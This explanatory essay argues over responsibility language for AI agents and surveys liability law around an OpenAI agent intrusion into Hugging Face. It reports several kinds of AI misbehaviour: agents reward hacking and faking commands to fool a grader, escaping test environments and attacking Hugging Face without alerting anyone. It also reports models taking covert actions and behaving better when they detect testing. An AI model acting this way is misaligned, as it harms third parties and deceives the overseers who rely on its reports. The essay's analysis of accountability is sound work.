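The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* described the argument that followed as a battle over language, in which word choices can shift responsibility from a company to the AI it built. In *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) noted that neither report used the word "civilizations". OpenAI's explanation was reward hacking, extreme persistence and unauthorised communication, none of which requires an agent to feel loyalty or fear death. Olson wrote that a scientist could narrate a viral infection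 in the same heroic style. She accepted that the danger was real but concluded that the failures were human.

Patel's critics tend to overlook how harshly he criticized OpenAI. He wrote that it had carelessly given its models impossible tasks and had "gotten lazy" about grading them. He also complained that no independent party had examined the last stage of the incident, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems. An accountability forum could use these points, even if they fit poorly with his reference to Alexander the Great.

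In an addendum, Patel defended his wording by arguing that nobody could make sense of the agents' behaviour without words like "intention" and "collaboration". He is right about some of these words. An investigator who reads "The agents faked commands so that a grader would think they had solved the task properly" knows what kind of defect to look for, and would lose the most important information if the sentence stopped before "so that". Even Semafor's *OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack reveals questions about AI predictability* (2026), which called Patel's word controversial, wrote of models "deciding, on their own" to hack into companies.

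The word "civilization" is harder to defend because it suggests a people that exists apart from OpenAI. Salvaggio notes in *Models Don't Go Rogue*, published in Cybernetic Forests, that 1,200 agents are not 1,200 different systems. Nearly all of the agents involved were copies of one model that OpenAI had trained and was running on its own computers.

Salvaggio's main complaint is that the word "rogue" hides three decisions by OpenAI. It switched off the model's safety mechanisms, set it impossible tasks, and left it a route to the outside world. He prefers "off leash". In his view, OpenAI trained a model to find weaknesses in software and then acted surprised when it found some. He compares news reports that leave out the people who made these decisions with journalists' older habit of writing as though they had no point of view. On this argument, calling a death rate indisputable omits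 whoever made the choices, as does saying that a model went rogue.

He overstates the first decision. OpenAI had disabled certain safeguards but had not removed all restraint, and some agents refused to join in because they judged the attack unethical. OpenAI had also tried to close the route to the outside. But a company that trains a model to get around security measures should expect it to get around some of them.

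### An older argument about builders

The same disagreement had come up in March 2023, when an open letter called on AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. The letter warned of "powerful digital minds" and cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper critical of large language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, replied that the minds were imaginary and that the harm came from people and corporations. They wanted the builders of these systems to be responsible for their products' outputs.

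Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) recommends that laws reserve the verb "decide" for people and institutions, and use words such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software. For example, a law should name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that made it and the threshold for a match, rather than refer to AI verifying someone's identity.

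This would be an excellent rule for most of the systems that insurers, lenders and courts have used, but it works less well for agents. A lawmaker who wanted to prevent another Hugging Face incident could not describe the event with "classify", "score" and "rank", because the agents searched for passwords, exchanged advice and attacked a company. The law can still give OpenAI the duty to prevent such an incident.

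### Why safety writers defend the word "misaligned"

Casey Newton, who edits the technology newsletter Platformer, was surprised by the hostile replies when he posted about the incident on social media. Some people called the incident a marketing stunt. Others said there was nothing to worry about because software has no intentions, or that the model was only imitating hacker stories in its training data. In Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, he argued that all of these replies invite people to stop thinking. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, accepts that attributing intent to models risks absolving the people who build them. But he thinks AI companies are responsible for their models and do not fully control them, and that this incident showed both.

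The marketing theory is weak because OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident and kept its largest planned run on hold, which is a lot to give up for publicity.

A more serious objection is that the models had only followed orders. "It's not gone rogue", one commentator told Scientific American, because it had done what it was asked to do and cheated along the way. The computer scientist Cal Newport also saw no rogue agent and thought the real issue was OpenAI's sloppiness. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that misalignment was always going to look like this. In the field's best-known thought experiment, an AI asked to make as many paperclips as possible is also doing what it was told when it converts the whole world into paperclips.

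In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander writes that the models disobeyed in one sense, because ExploitGym asks them to solve each puzzle by the intended method, but in another sense they did what their training had rewarded, "which is the whole problem". He quotes the writer Fiora Starlight, who blames OpenAI for prioritising raw ability over the model's values. In *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*, the blogger Zvi describes "a colossal failure of supervision and procedure" in addition to the misalignment. When these writers call a model misaligned, they are criticising the developer's work.

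Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, suspected that OpenAI had given some of the models no alignment training, in which case the incident couldn't show that such training fails. If he is right, calling those models misaligned is accurate but leaves out that OpenAI never trained them to be aligned, the fact that matters most in deciding whom to hold responsible.

### Whether the cause was in the model or the test

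After the incidents, OpenAI tested how a model's surroundings affect its behavior, and Anthropic tested how much the choice of model matters. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that normally surround ChatGPT could reduce the same model's tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic ran different models in the same simulated copy of one of its incidents. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

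The two results aren't directly comparable, because the companies ran different tests, and Anthropic warns that its simulation may not predict real behaviour. Still, they suggest that the surroundings mattered a great deal, as critics such as Salvaggio and Newport would expect, and that the model did too, as the safety writers would. The developer controlled both. OpenAI found that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the system became more frequent during one of the training runs behind its model, and that the training had reinforced them.

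More careful test design alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has recorded 44 cases in which large companies' agents faked their results, escaped from a test or did something that the user had not wanted.

The agents were also autonomous in the engineering sense. Anthropic's models each worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without a human stepping in. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a security researcher at Georgetown University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that OpenAI's model "did this hack all by itself, as far as we can tell". The people worth questioning were those who trained the model, approved the test and let it continue. An investigator who refused to accept that the model acted on its own might waste time looking for an employee who had ordered the attack.

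### Evidence of scheming

Establishing that a model is scheming is harder, because it requires evidence about what the model is trying to hide. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, compares research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human meanings into them. The paper argues that AI researchers risk doing the same, and calls for clearer theories, proper control conditions and less talk of what models want.

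Some of the evidence has improved since then. In September 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research reported that OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions in 13% of test cases, and that special training cut this to 0.4%. They found that models behaved better when they detected that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not have been real. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 with altered evidence, which is close to the controls that Summerfield and colleagues wanted. The reruns overturned a conclusion that Anthropic had based on reading the model's reasoning.

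Nobody had asked the agents in the Hugging Face incident to deceive anyone, which counters another objection, that researchers had staged their demonstrations. Patel reports that METR and Redwood found obvious tampering in at least 7% of the transcripts they saw, where agents had faked commands to make it look as if they had solved a task legitimately. Many agents noted that the attack was unethical, but none tried to alert a human.

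Such concealment fits part of the definition of scheming. But the agents seem to have been trying only to pass a test, and they went about it badly. Most already had the right answers and kept going on the assumption that the grader would also check their method, which OpenAI's version did not do. Anthropic found no attempts at concealment in its own four incidents, so "reckless" describes those better than "scheming".

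### Grok's apology

In other cases, a machine gets credit for an act when it only produced the text a user requested. In late December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok produced a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. In early January 2026, several news outlets reported that Grok had apologised. Ars Technica pointed out that a user had asked the chatbot to write a heartfelt apology. Grok had also written a defiant refusal to apologise when asked for one. Meanwhile, xAI was answering reporters with an automatic message that read "Legacy Media Lies".

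An apology normally comes from someone who can explain what went wrong and promise to do better. Grok could do neither, because it had no control over xAI's safeguards. Readers who saw only the headlines could reasonably have thought that the company had responded. The agents at Hugging Face, by contrast, had done what reporters attributed to them.

### Safety advocates and liability

Many of the people most worried about dangerous, uncontrolled models want developers to pay for the harm such models cause, which suggests that talk of these models is not mainly a way to excuse developers. Alexander welcomed bills in Congress that would place new duties on developers, and the law professor Gabriel Weil has built a theory of liability on the fear that advanced AI may escape human control.

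In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that developers should face strict liability for harm from the most dangerous kinds of AI. He also argues that ordinary damages give a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company and its insurers could pay. He therefore proposes adding punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

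Suppose a developer's methods cause one disaster costing 10 billion for every 1,000 accidents costing 1 million each, and the developer could pay at most 1 billion after a disaster, leaving 9 billion unpaid. If courts add 9 million in punitive damages to each of the 1,000 accidents, the developer faces the full cost of the risk while it can still afford to pay. Courts would have to estimate how often an accident might have turned into a disaster. Nobody has good data on that, and investigating near misses is one of the few ways to get some.

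Weil disagrees with Bender, Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots coauthors about how seriously to take the idea of a machine beyond human control, but they agree that its builder should answer for what it does. Under strict liability, OpenAI could not defend itself by proving that no human directed the attack on Hugging Face. The victim would have to show only that OpenAI's models caused the damage and that running them was the kind of dangerous activity the rule covers.

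## How courts, legislatures and regulators treat the claim that the AI acted alone

Weil's rule is a proposal, so for now people harmed by AI systems have to rely on laws that legislators mostly wrote with human wrongdoers in mind. Under many of these laws, a company gains little by saying its AI acted alone. The claim helps most where the law requires proof of what somebody knew or intended.

### Air Canada's chatbot

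In 2022 Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral. Air Canada's chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount later. But the airline only accepted applications before the flight, and it refused to pay him the difference. Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, and in February 2024 it ordered the airline to pay him $812.02 in damages, interest and fees.

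The phrase that made the case famous, which described Air Canada's chatbot as a "separate legal entity", appears to be the tribunal's own summary of the airline's argument. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI and liability, repeats a BBC report that attributes the phrase to the airline. But in the passage quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025), the tribunal says the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and adds that "in effect" this makes the chatbot a separate entity. As the tribunal describes it, the airline's argument was broader than an autonomy claim, since it would also have excused the airline for anything its human staff told customers.

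The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy by following a link. The tribunal saw no reason he should have known to trust one page of the website over another.

The best-known legal claim that an AI acted on its own failed completely, though the airline may never have made that claim explicitly. The decision doesn't bind any court, but nobody has offered a substantial argument against it.

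### Workday's hiring software

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was turned down every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday instead of the employers. Workday answered that it only supplied a tool and that its customers made the decisions.

In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent, in the older legal sense of a person or company to whom someone hands part of their own job. Lin contrasted Workday's software with a spreadsheet that an employer might use to sort applicants. Mobley alleged that the software did more than apply the employer's criteria, because it recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin reasoned that companies could escape the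 discrimination laws by switching to software if the law treated software differently from a human doing the same work.

Workday therefore had good reason to play down how much its product decided, because the more the software did by itself, the more Workday looked like a participant in hiring. *Norris* had held an employer liable for its suppliers' pension tables, and Lin's ruling means that a supplier may be liable too.

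Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but kept his disparate impact claims, which don't require proof of intent. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action that other applicants aged 40 or over could join. The group could be very large, because Workday had told the court that its software was used to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates.

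### California's ban on the defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed someone from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". This covers developers, deployers and anyone who adapts another company's model. The bill defines AI broadly enough to include anything from a search engine to a frontier model. It applies only to civil cases.

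The statute still allows defendants to raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to present evidence that someone else was at fault.

Suppose a bookkeeping firm's AI agent sends $50,000 of a client's money to a fraudster, and the client sues the firm for negligence. She has to show that the firm owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss. The firm can't defend itself by saying that the agent acted alone. But it can argue that it tested the agent properly, that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the mistake, or that she ignored two warnings from her bank. If the jury accepts either of the first two defenses, she may get nothing.

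Supporters and opponents disagreed about how much the bill would change. TechNet, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that the bill risked creating strict liability for any harm associated with AI. The committee replied that the bill left the basis for liability unchanged and only removed a "theoretical defense" that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably fail anyway. The Senate committee also knew of no defendant who had used the defence successfully, and the only attempt it cited was Air Canada's. Chamber of Progress, another trade group, objected that the bill barred a defence before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue. That is a fair description of the bill, but a weak reason to keep a bad defence available in the meantime.

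TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce later made a narrower objection. They accepted the bill's aim but worried that judges might exclude all evidence about how an AI system had behaved, even when it was relevant to causation or foreseeability. The version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in June 2025 had no list of permitted defences. The final law has one, which closely follows the trade groups' wording.

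According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, another committee had expected defendants to argue that an autonomous AI "acted unforeseeably", and thought the bill would rule out that argument. The final text, however, expressly lets defendants present evidence about foreseeability. A company can therefore still make the most plausible part of an autonomy claim, provided it bases the argument on what its staff could have known rather than on the AI's autonomy.

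AB 316 therefore mostly restates existing law, but it could still affect how juries divide fault in some trials. Like the participants in Joo's experiment with Tony, a California jury may have to divide a fixed total. The statute mentions only the fault of "any other person or entity", so a company probably can't ask the jury to assign a share to its software.

No court is known to have applied AB 316 yet. The first prominent opportunity came on 29 September 2026, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face intrusion. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes the suit's central claim that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST is seeking an injunction against further break-ins rather than money. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents'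 Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the complaint cites AB 316 to preempt the argument that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

The court may never reach that question. LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, so it must show that it was injured itself. It says its staff spent dozens of hours briefing regulators and the public about the incident instead of working on other projects. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, but a judge may find this one weaker. Hugging Face would have a much simpler case but has not sued.

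California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed his own suit on 16 November. He blames the intrusion on OpenAI's lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) quotes the company's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI". In that reply, OpenAI objects to unequal treatment rather than blaming the agents. The objection is reasonable, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed similar incidents.

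### Hacking laws and intent

AB 316 can't help a plaintiff who has to prove what a company knew. LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers someone who "knowingly" accesses a system without permission or causes someone else to. If OpenAI replies that nobody there knew about the break-in, it is denying part of what LASST has to prove, not offering the AI's autonomy as a defence.

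The same problem arises under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law. Tucker (2026) asked former federal prosecutors about it for the Associated Press article *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*. Kiran Raj said the law repeatedly requires someone to act "knowingly" or "intentionally", and there was no sign the companies had told their agents to enter anyone's network. He thought that even if an agent did intend something, it would be hard to attribute that intention to the company. Michael Zweiback was less sure. He said prosecutors have laws they could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and would have to decide whether to make an example of one.

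Tucker also quotes Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, who compares the developers to someone who owns a tiger and leaves its cage unlocked. The comparison works well for compensation, since the owner should have known what a tiger might do. It is a poor fit for hacking charges because they require intent, and the owner was only careless.

At a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, illustrated how odd the legal result is by suggesting that "AI agent" be replaced with "OpenAI employee" in any of the long reports on the incident. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, quotes him as saying that the edited report would "read like a criminal indictment" containing the defendant's own confession. A company can be guilty of a crime that its employees committed in the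 course of their work. When an agent does the same things, there is no employee whose intention the law can attribute to the company.

Johnson quotes the attorney Elimu Kajunju, who says that only the first company could claim not to have known what its agents might do. After several incidents, in his view, another incident would be at least "knowing". That argument would be strong in a negligence case but is weaker in a criminal one, because the Justice Department's guidance says prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. A developer that expects some break-ins still doesn't know about any particular one while it is happening.

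OpenAI's conduct could narrow that gap. LASST's complaint alleges that the company took a compromised part of its system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests on 7 July, and that agents then broke into Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. If OpenAI's records showed that managers understood, before restarting the tests, what the agents had been doing, the company would find it much harder to say that it didn't know.

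The law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) proposes a way around the intent problem. It argues that a company that disables safeguards on a capable model connected to outside networks could be liable under a section of the CFAA that has a recklessness standard. But that section applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage as a result, so a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was intentional.

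The best-known precedent is also limited to intended access. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that spread across the early internet and did far more damage than he had meant it to. An appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended to access other people's computers, even if he hadn't intended the damage. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted its agents to enter Hugging Face's computers, so the ruling may not apply there.

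The FBI's director, Kash Patel, seems to read the law similarly. He told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". The Justice Department has said only that it will investigate anyone in AI who breaks criminal law. By late September, the FBI had not announced any investigation of the companies.

### When "only a tool" protects the company

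Critics of autonomy claims often want courts to treat AI as a tool. An appeals court did so in *Amazon v. Perplexity* in August 2026, and the ruling helped the developer. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site, but Perplexity let the assistant keep using it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and California's computer crime law, and in March it won an order blocking the assistant.

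The appeals court lifted the order. As Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains, the CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and "whoever" means a person. Techdirt quotes the court as saying that the assistant, however advanced, "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the customer had used the tool to enter Amazon's site, because the requests came from the customer's browser and Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. California's law also covers people who cause the access, but the court applied largely the same reasoning to it, according to *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

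Calling an AI system a tool means that some person must answer for what it does, but that person may be a customer making a routine purchase rather than the developer.

The ruling is less useful to OpenAI. *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) reports that the court stressed that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" and needs direction from its user. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customer directing them and ran on OpenAI's own computers. If they were tools, OpenAI was the only one using them. That would mean OpenAI gained access, but LASST would still need to prove that the company acted knowingly.

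### Proposals to change the hacking laws

Ohm told the subcommittee that existing laws on negligence, defective products and unfair business practices might already apply, but he wants Congress to pass a clearer statute. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that he expects "a lot of confusing case law" without one. He recommends strict liability when an agent causes physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. He also suggested that victims of an agent's cyberattack should be able to sue its developer or deployer under the CFAA, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

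Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's chairman, said, "if you break it, you pay for it." He and Senator Chris Murphy want to impose civil and criminal penalties on AI companies for hacking by their agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have introduced a bill, while LaCasse says they announced plans for one. Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

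Civil liability for damage caused by an AI system is easier to justify than criminal liability. The intent requirement in criminal law also protects a student whose homework script accesses the wrong server by accident, and Congress would have to be careful not to criminalize such mistakes. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead a Justice Department cybersecurity unit, doubts that rewriting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act would help much, partly because such laws are meant to be technology-neutral. Making a company pay for the damage would give it a reason to be careful without anyone having to decide whether it had criminal intent.

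### The Federal Trade Commission

Consumer protection law doesn't usually depend on intent. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a business practice as unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. It can also act against deceptive practices, such as a false promise about safety.

At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson criticised language that anthropomorphises AI agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability for outcomes they had caused, Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC*. Ferguson said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks what to do about the tool. Within a week, news reports confirmed that the FTC had opened a formal investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit that had investigated the Hugging Face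 incident. The investigation reportedly covers the companies' controls on agents, their handling of consumer data and the incidents in which agents left their test environments.

Ferguson is reluctant to regulate AI. In 2024 he objected when the FTC penalised Rytr, the maker of a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, because he thought a developer shouldn't be punished for what others might do with a general-purpose product. The agency cancelled the penalty after he became chairman. His position on Rytr is reasonably consistent with his position on OpenAI, because a Rytr customer would have chosen to deceive people, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents.

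His analogy doesn't fully fit, because a tool does what someone told it to do and nobody told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A better comparison would be a company that runs a powerful machine without its guards. The FTC could ask why OpenAI had left the monitors off without denying that the agents chose the target.

It may have more trouble finding an injured consumer, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model and the direct victim was another company. State attorneys general face the same difficulty. MLex (2026) reports that some observers think consumer protection law may not fit internal tests of products that aren't on sale. Still, Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI, and Pennsylvania has joined a coalition of 15 states demanding answers (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Even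 if no state wins a penalty, a subpoena can obtain the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability requires.

### Driverless cars

Legislators have considered autonomous cars for longer than any other autonomous machine, and some have used the label "self-driving" to move responsibility from the driver to the company.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if a company, which may be the manufacturer, takes responsibility for how it drives. While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for speeding or dangerous driving. That person must still take over when the car gives enough warning, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts. The company can face fines or lose its authorisation, and it commits a crime if it hides important safety information from the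 regulator. Under an earlier law, an injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

The Act also restricts companies from marketing a car as self-driving unless it is authorised as such. A manufacturer that wants to use the term therefore has to accept the duties that come with authorisation. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027, so nobody yet knows how well it will work after a serious crash.

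In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi after an illegal U-turn but had nobody to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The DMV also grants the permits that Waymo needs to operate, which gives it more leverage over the company than an ordinary traffic fine would.

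### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla called its driver assistance system "Autopilot", which suggested autonomy to buyers, but told drivers that they had to pay attention and were responsible for the car. If someone sued, Tesla could cite those warnings to deny that the system was autonomous.

In 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla blamed McGee, who had been speeding and had overridden part of the system by pressing the accelerator. The plaintiffs said that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for and had exaggerated what it could do.

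In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict.

McGee, the driver, hardly fits the idea of a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, because he could have kept his eyes on the road. The jury gave him most of the blame but didn't accept that his fault excused Tesla. Punitive damages also made Tesla owe much more than its one-third share of the blame would suggest.

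In December 2025 a California administrative judge found that Tesla's use of the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" had misled consumers, and recommended suspending the company's licences to make and sell cars in the state. The Department of Motor Vehicles gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and dropped the threat of suspension in February 2026 after the company did so.

### Legal personhood

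A company could avoid more of the blame for its AI system if the law treated the system as a person that could owe money and be sued. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider eventually making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they cause. This was one of several options for compensating victims, along with compulsory insurance and a compensation fund.

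More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against electronic personhood for robots. If a robot were liable for harm, its victims could recover only what it owned, so a company could keep its profits and shift its liability to machines that own nothing. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and two legal scholars warned in 2017 that people might use artificial persons as liability shields in this way. The European Commission never proposed electronic personhood, and in 2020 the European Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

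The American states of Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have passed laws that deny personhood to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further, barring AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors and making their owners or users responsible for harm. Such laws stop a company from blaming its AI as a separate legal person, but the company can still make the simpler claim that it could not have foreseen what its software did.

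The best argument for AI personhood concerns systems with no identifiable owner. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Joel Leibo, Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that personhood is a bundle of rights and duties, and that societies can grant parts of it to solve practical problems without settling whether the machine is conscious. They point to maritime law, which lets a creditor sue and seize a ship when its owner is far away. Similarly, if an AI agent had to hold money or insurance before it could operate, victims might have something to claim against.

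Seizing the agent's account would have helped Scott Shambaugh somewhat in the matplotlib case, but registering the agent's operator would have helped him more, because an operator can be asked to explain what happened. The argument that an AI's owner may be impossible to find doesn't apply to a company such as OpenAI, which is easy to locate.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* argues that giving AI agents legal duties could make it easier to hold the companies behind them liable. Some scholars want companies to answer for their AI agents as employers answer for their staff. But an employer is liable on this basis only if the employee has committed a legal wrong, and software that owes no duties can't commit one. Legal status for the machine could then add to the company's responsibility, whereas the Parliament's version might have replaced it.

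Employers generally aren't liable for what employees do entirely outside the job. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection asks whether, under employer-style liability, the owner of a rogue AI could use the same defense. OpenAI could argue that breaking into Hugging Face was never part of its agents' work, and LASST could reply that the agents did it to pass OpenAI's test.

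### Product liability in Europe

The European Union has dealt with AI mostly through rules on defective products. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people who sue over a company's fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output unless the company showed otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

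The revised Product Liability Directive is still in place and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A person who suffers harm has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Several of the directive's rules make an autonomy claim less useful. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after it goes on sale. The preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. This comes close to answering Matthias, who thought that no one could be held responsible for such behaviour. The directive requires the manufacturer to pay without claiming that it deserves blame.

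Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and can presume that the product was defective if it refuses. They can also presume a defect when the claimant has shown that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Someone injured by a neural network therefore doesn't have to identify the specific technical fault.

Manufacturers still have one defence that resembles the claim that the AI acted alone. They can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence for some products. The test is demanding because it covers anything that someone in the field could have discovered, even if the company did not know it. After the incidents of 2026, a developer would struggle to meet this test for an agent that breaks out of a test environment.

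The directive doesn't cover many of the harms AI systems cause. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data that they don't use for professional purposes. If a hiring program rejected an applicant because of her age, she would have to rely on discrimination law. A company in Hugging Face's position would instead have to prove fault under national law, without the help the withdrawn proposal might have given it.

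## What the framing does to oversight

The evidence available to prove fault depends partly on how investigators picture the system. They look at what the person in charge did if they think of the system as a tool, but test the system itself if they think of it as an agent with its own tendencies. Either way, they can easily miss the managers who decided what the person and the machine would each do.

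### The operator as crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, so operators had to infer its level from a tank that stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with the pipe that set off the accident, but had kept the reactor running.

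Elish's most useful point is that regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, even though the handover itself may be the problem. A pilot who has spent hours watching screens suddenly has to fly by hand. Certification doesn't cover that difficulty, so the failure is attributed to the pilot by default. Elish sees this pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and one of the two junior pilots pulled the plane into a stall. American news reports focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them.

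Operators don't always take the blame. The technicians who ran the Therac-25 radiation machine largely escaped it. They couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned, and months of inquiries had pointed to the manufacturer before the press reported the story. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form right after a sudden, well-publicised accident. She chose her cases to illustrate the idea and doesn't measure how often crumple zones form, but the experiments in which people blamed drivers of partly automated cars for unavoidable crashes also support her idea.

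### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Soon afterwards, the local police chief told a reporter that Uber would probably not be at fault and that charges against the backup driver were possible.

The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault. The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never correctly predicted her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a crash was imminent. Uber had designed it not to brake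 hard if braking could only soften a crash, so it relied on the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, to intervene. She had looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again about one second before it.

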